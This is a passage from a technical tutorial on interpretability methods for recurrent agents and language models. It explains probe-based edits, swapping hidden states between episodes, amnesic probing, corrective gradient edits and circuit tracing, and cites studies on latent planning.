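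Copies of the information may remain elsewhere. Bush and colleagues could decode the route from each of a DRC's three layers, so after an edit to one layer, the other two may still encode the original route. In another of the multimodal language models, Emu3, Zhang and colleagues found that removing their direction from either early or late layers produced very similar patterns of errors across tasks, and they suggest that the model has redundant copies.

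Finally, the edit may create a state that the network never visits by itself. Adding a long weight vector can take entries of $h$ well outside their normal range of −1 to 1. Edits to $c$ can be ineffective because $\tanh$ saturates. For example, raising an entry of $c$ from 2 to 5 changes its $\tanh$ only from 0.96 to 1.00. To make such states less likely, the investigator can record the probe's scores in ordinary "left" episodes and choose $\alpha$ so that the edited state's score falls within their usual range. The edited state as a whole may still be unusual.

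### What a failed edit leaves open

If an edit fails, the investigator can conclude only that this change, at this time and strength, did not have the expected effect on the measured behaviour. The agent may still use the information. In the fork task, it might rely on a copy in $c$ while the investigator edits $h$, or it might restore the original route before it turns.

The number of trials also matters. If none of 40 edited episodes ends in a changed turn, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent, a rate that would be ordinary for most of Taufeeque and colleagues' probes.

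When a probe edit fails to change the agent's turn, replacing the entire recurrent state with one from an episode that ended on the other side helps explain why. If the replacement changes the turn, the turn depends on the state and the edit probably missed the relevant part. If it doesn't, the agent may not depend on its state at that step, perhaps because it will see another sign later.

### Swapping states between episodes

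In the fork task with a sign at the start, an investigator could take the state at step 5 of a right-turn episode and put it into a left-turn episode with the same walls. If the agent then turns right, the swapped state must have determined the route, because the swap doesn't change the agent's view. The swapped state is also one that the network produced itself.

Rodrigues and Kang took 250 pairs of puzzles and replaced a hidden state from one puzzle with that from the other. In Sudoku, replacing the slow state at the fifth of 16 steps reduced accuracy by 60.6 points, and the answers shifted towards the other puzzle's solution. Replacing the fast state reduced accuracy by only 2.3 points.

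In the mazes, swapping the fast state reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points from the fifth step onward, while swapping the slow state had little effect until the last step. The probes did not reveal this difference, since they could decode whether the path was valid from either state with over 90 per cent accuracy.

Setting the fast state to zero at a single step never reduced the share of valid paths by more than 4.5 points, far less than swapping it did. The network may be able to rebuild a blank state from the maze, which is still in its input, but keep using a plausible state from the wrong maze. A test that deletes information can therefore miss an effect that swapping reveals.

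A full swap does not show which part of the state mattered. To test the probe's direction alone, the investigator can give state $h_A$ the same probe score as state $h_B$:

$$h_A' = h_A + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\,(h_B \cdot p - h_A \cdot p).$$

With $p = (2,1)$, $h_A = (2, 0)$ and $h_B = (-1, 1)$, the result is $(0, -1)$. Its score is −1, the same as $h_B$'s, but it still differs from $h_B$ in the direction perpendicular to $p$.

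In the fork task with two signs, swaps can also help distinguish a remembered sign from a chosen route. Before the agent sees the second sign, the investigator swaps in a state from an episode in which the first sign pointed left. If the second sign reverses the first and the agent turns right, the swapped state contained a memory of the sign, which the agent combined with the new information. If the agent still turns left, it may have committed to a route too early.

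### Removing information and correcting mistakes

In amnesic probing, which Elazar and others introduced in 2021, researchers remove the information a probe decodes and measure how the network's behaviour changes. Removing one direction often leaves enough information for a new probe to decode the same variable, so researchers commonly fit a probe, delete its direction, and repeat until a new probe does no better than chance. As a control, they delete the same number of random directions.

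If the fork agent relies on the deleted information, it should still reach the fork but turn correctly only about half the time. The method can miss information that a linear probe cannot find. If the state stores the two signs separately, a linear probe for the turn performs at chance before any deletion, so the procedure deletes nothing and the agent can still multiply the signs to choose its turn.

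The investigator can also try to improve the agent's behaviour by correcting its state. When the sign pointed left but the probe's score favours "right", a small step along the gradient of the probe's log loss makes the state look more like "left":

$$h' = h + \eta\,\big(1 - \sigma(p \cdot h)\big)\,p.$$

The number $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction, and $\sigma$ converts the score into the probability of "left". The correction is large when the probe strongly favours the wrong side and almost disappears when it favours the correct one. If the agent then makes fewer mistakes at the fork, this is better evidence that it acts on what the probe decodes than a drop in performance would be, because random damage rarely improves performance.

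Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found this asymmetry in Qwen-3 language models. A model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". To identify features for the planned word, the researchers used transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that break a layer's computation into many features, with only a few active at once.

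The researchers set these features to zero when a model had chosen the right article and multiplied them by five when it had chosen the wrong one. Zeroing the features made the models worse at choosing the article and boosting them made the models better, but almost only when the correct article was "an", the less common one. Zeroing random features also sometimes hurt performance, but boosting them did not improve it.

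The difference between "a" and "an" matters for other experiments. If the fork agent turns right by default, it may need a stored route only to turn left. An investigator who averages over both turns would then measure about half of the effect on left turns.

### Following the weights

Edits show that one part of the network affects another, but not how. Hanna and Ameisen also calculated how strongly each feature directly increased or decreased the others, and assembled these effects into a circuit. In the largest model they analysed this way, features for "accountant" activated features that favoured "an".

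They checked the circuit by boosting the planned-word features while holding all other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, and the edit did harm as often as it helped. The planned word must therefore have influenced the article mostly through other features, which rules out the simpler explanation that the vector for "accountant" just happened to point towards "an".

In a small LSTM agent, the last part of this calculation is simple. Suppose the output layer multiplies $h$ by one weight vector for "left", $u_L$, and another for "right", $u_R$. At the fork, entry $j$ of the state adds

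$$(u_L - u_R)_j \; o_j \tanh(c_j)$$

to the advantage of "left". The stored sign's entry of $h$ is 0.62 at the fork, so if the weight difference is 3, the sign contributes about 1.85. If everything else contributes −0.20, the total is 1.65 and the agent goes left with a probability of 84 per cent. Without the stored sign, the probability would be 45 per cent.

Comparing a probe of $h$ with $u_L - u_R$ also shows, before any edit, whether the policy uses the probe's direction at the fork. Earlier in the corridor, the state affects the turn through the gates of every later step, so the investigator would have to trace its effect through all of them, and the result would depend on what the agent saw along the way.

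Taufeeque and colleagues replaced their Sokoban agent's output layers with a combination of their readouts of its next move. The new agent could play on boards of any size and solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than the training boards in both dimensions. The readouts therefore contained enough information to solve some levels, though the original output layers may have used the same channels differently.
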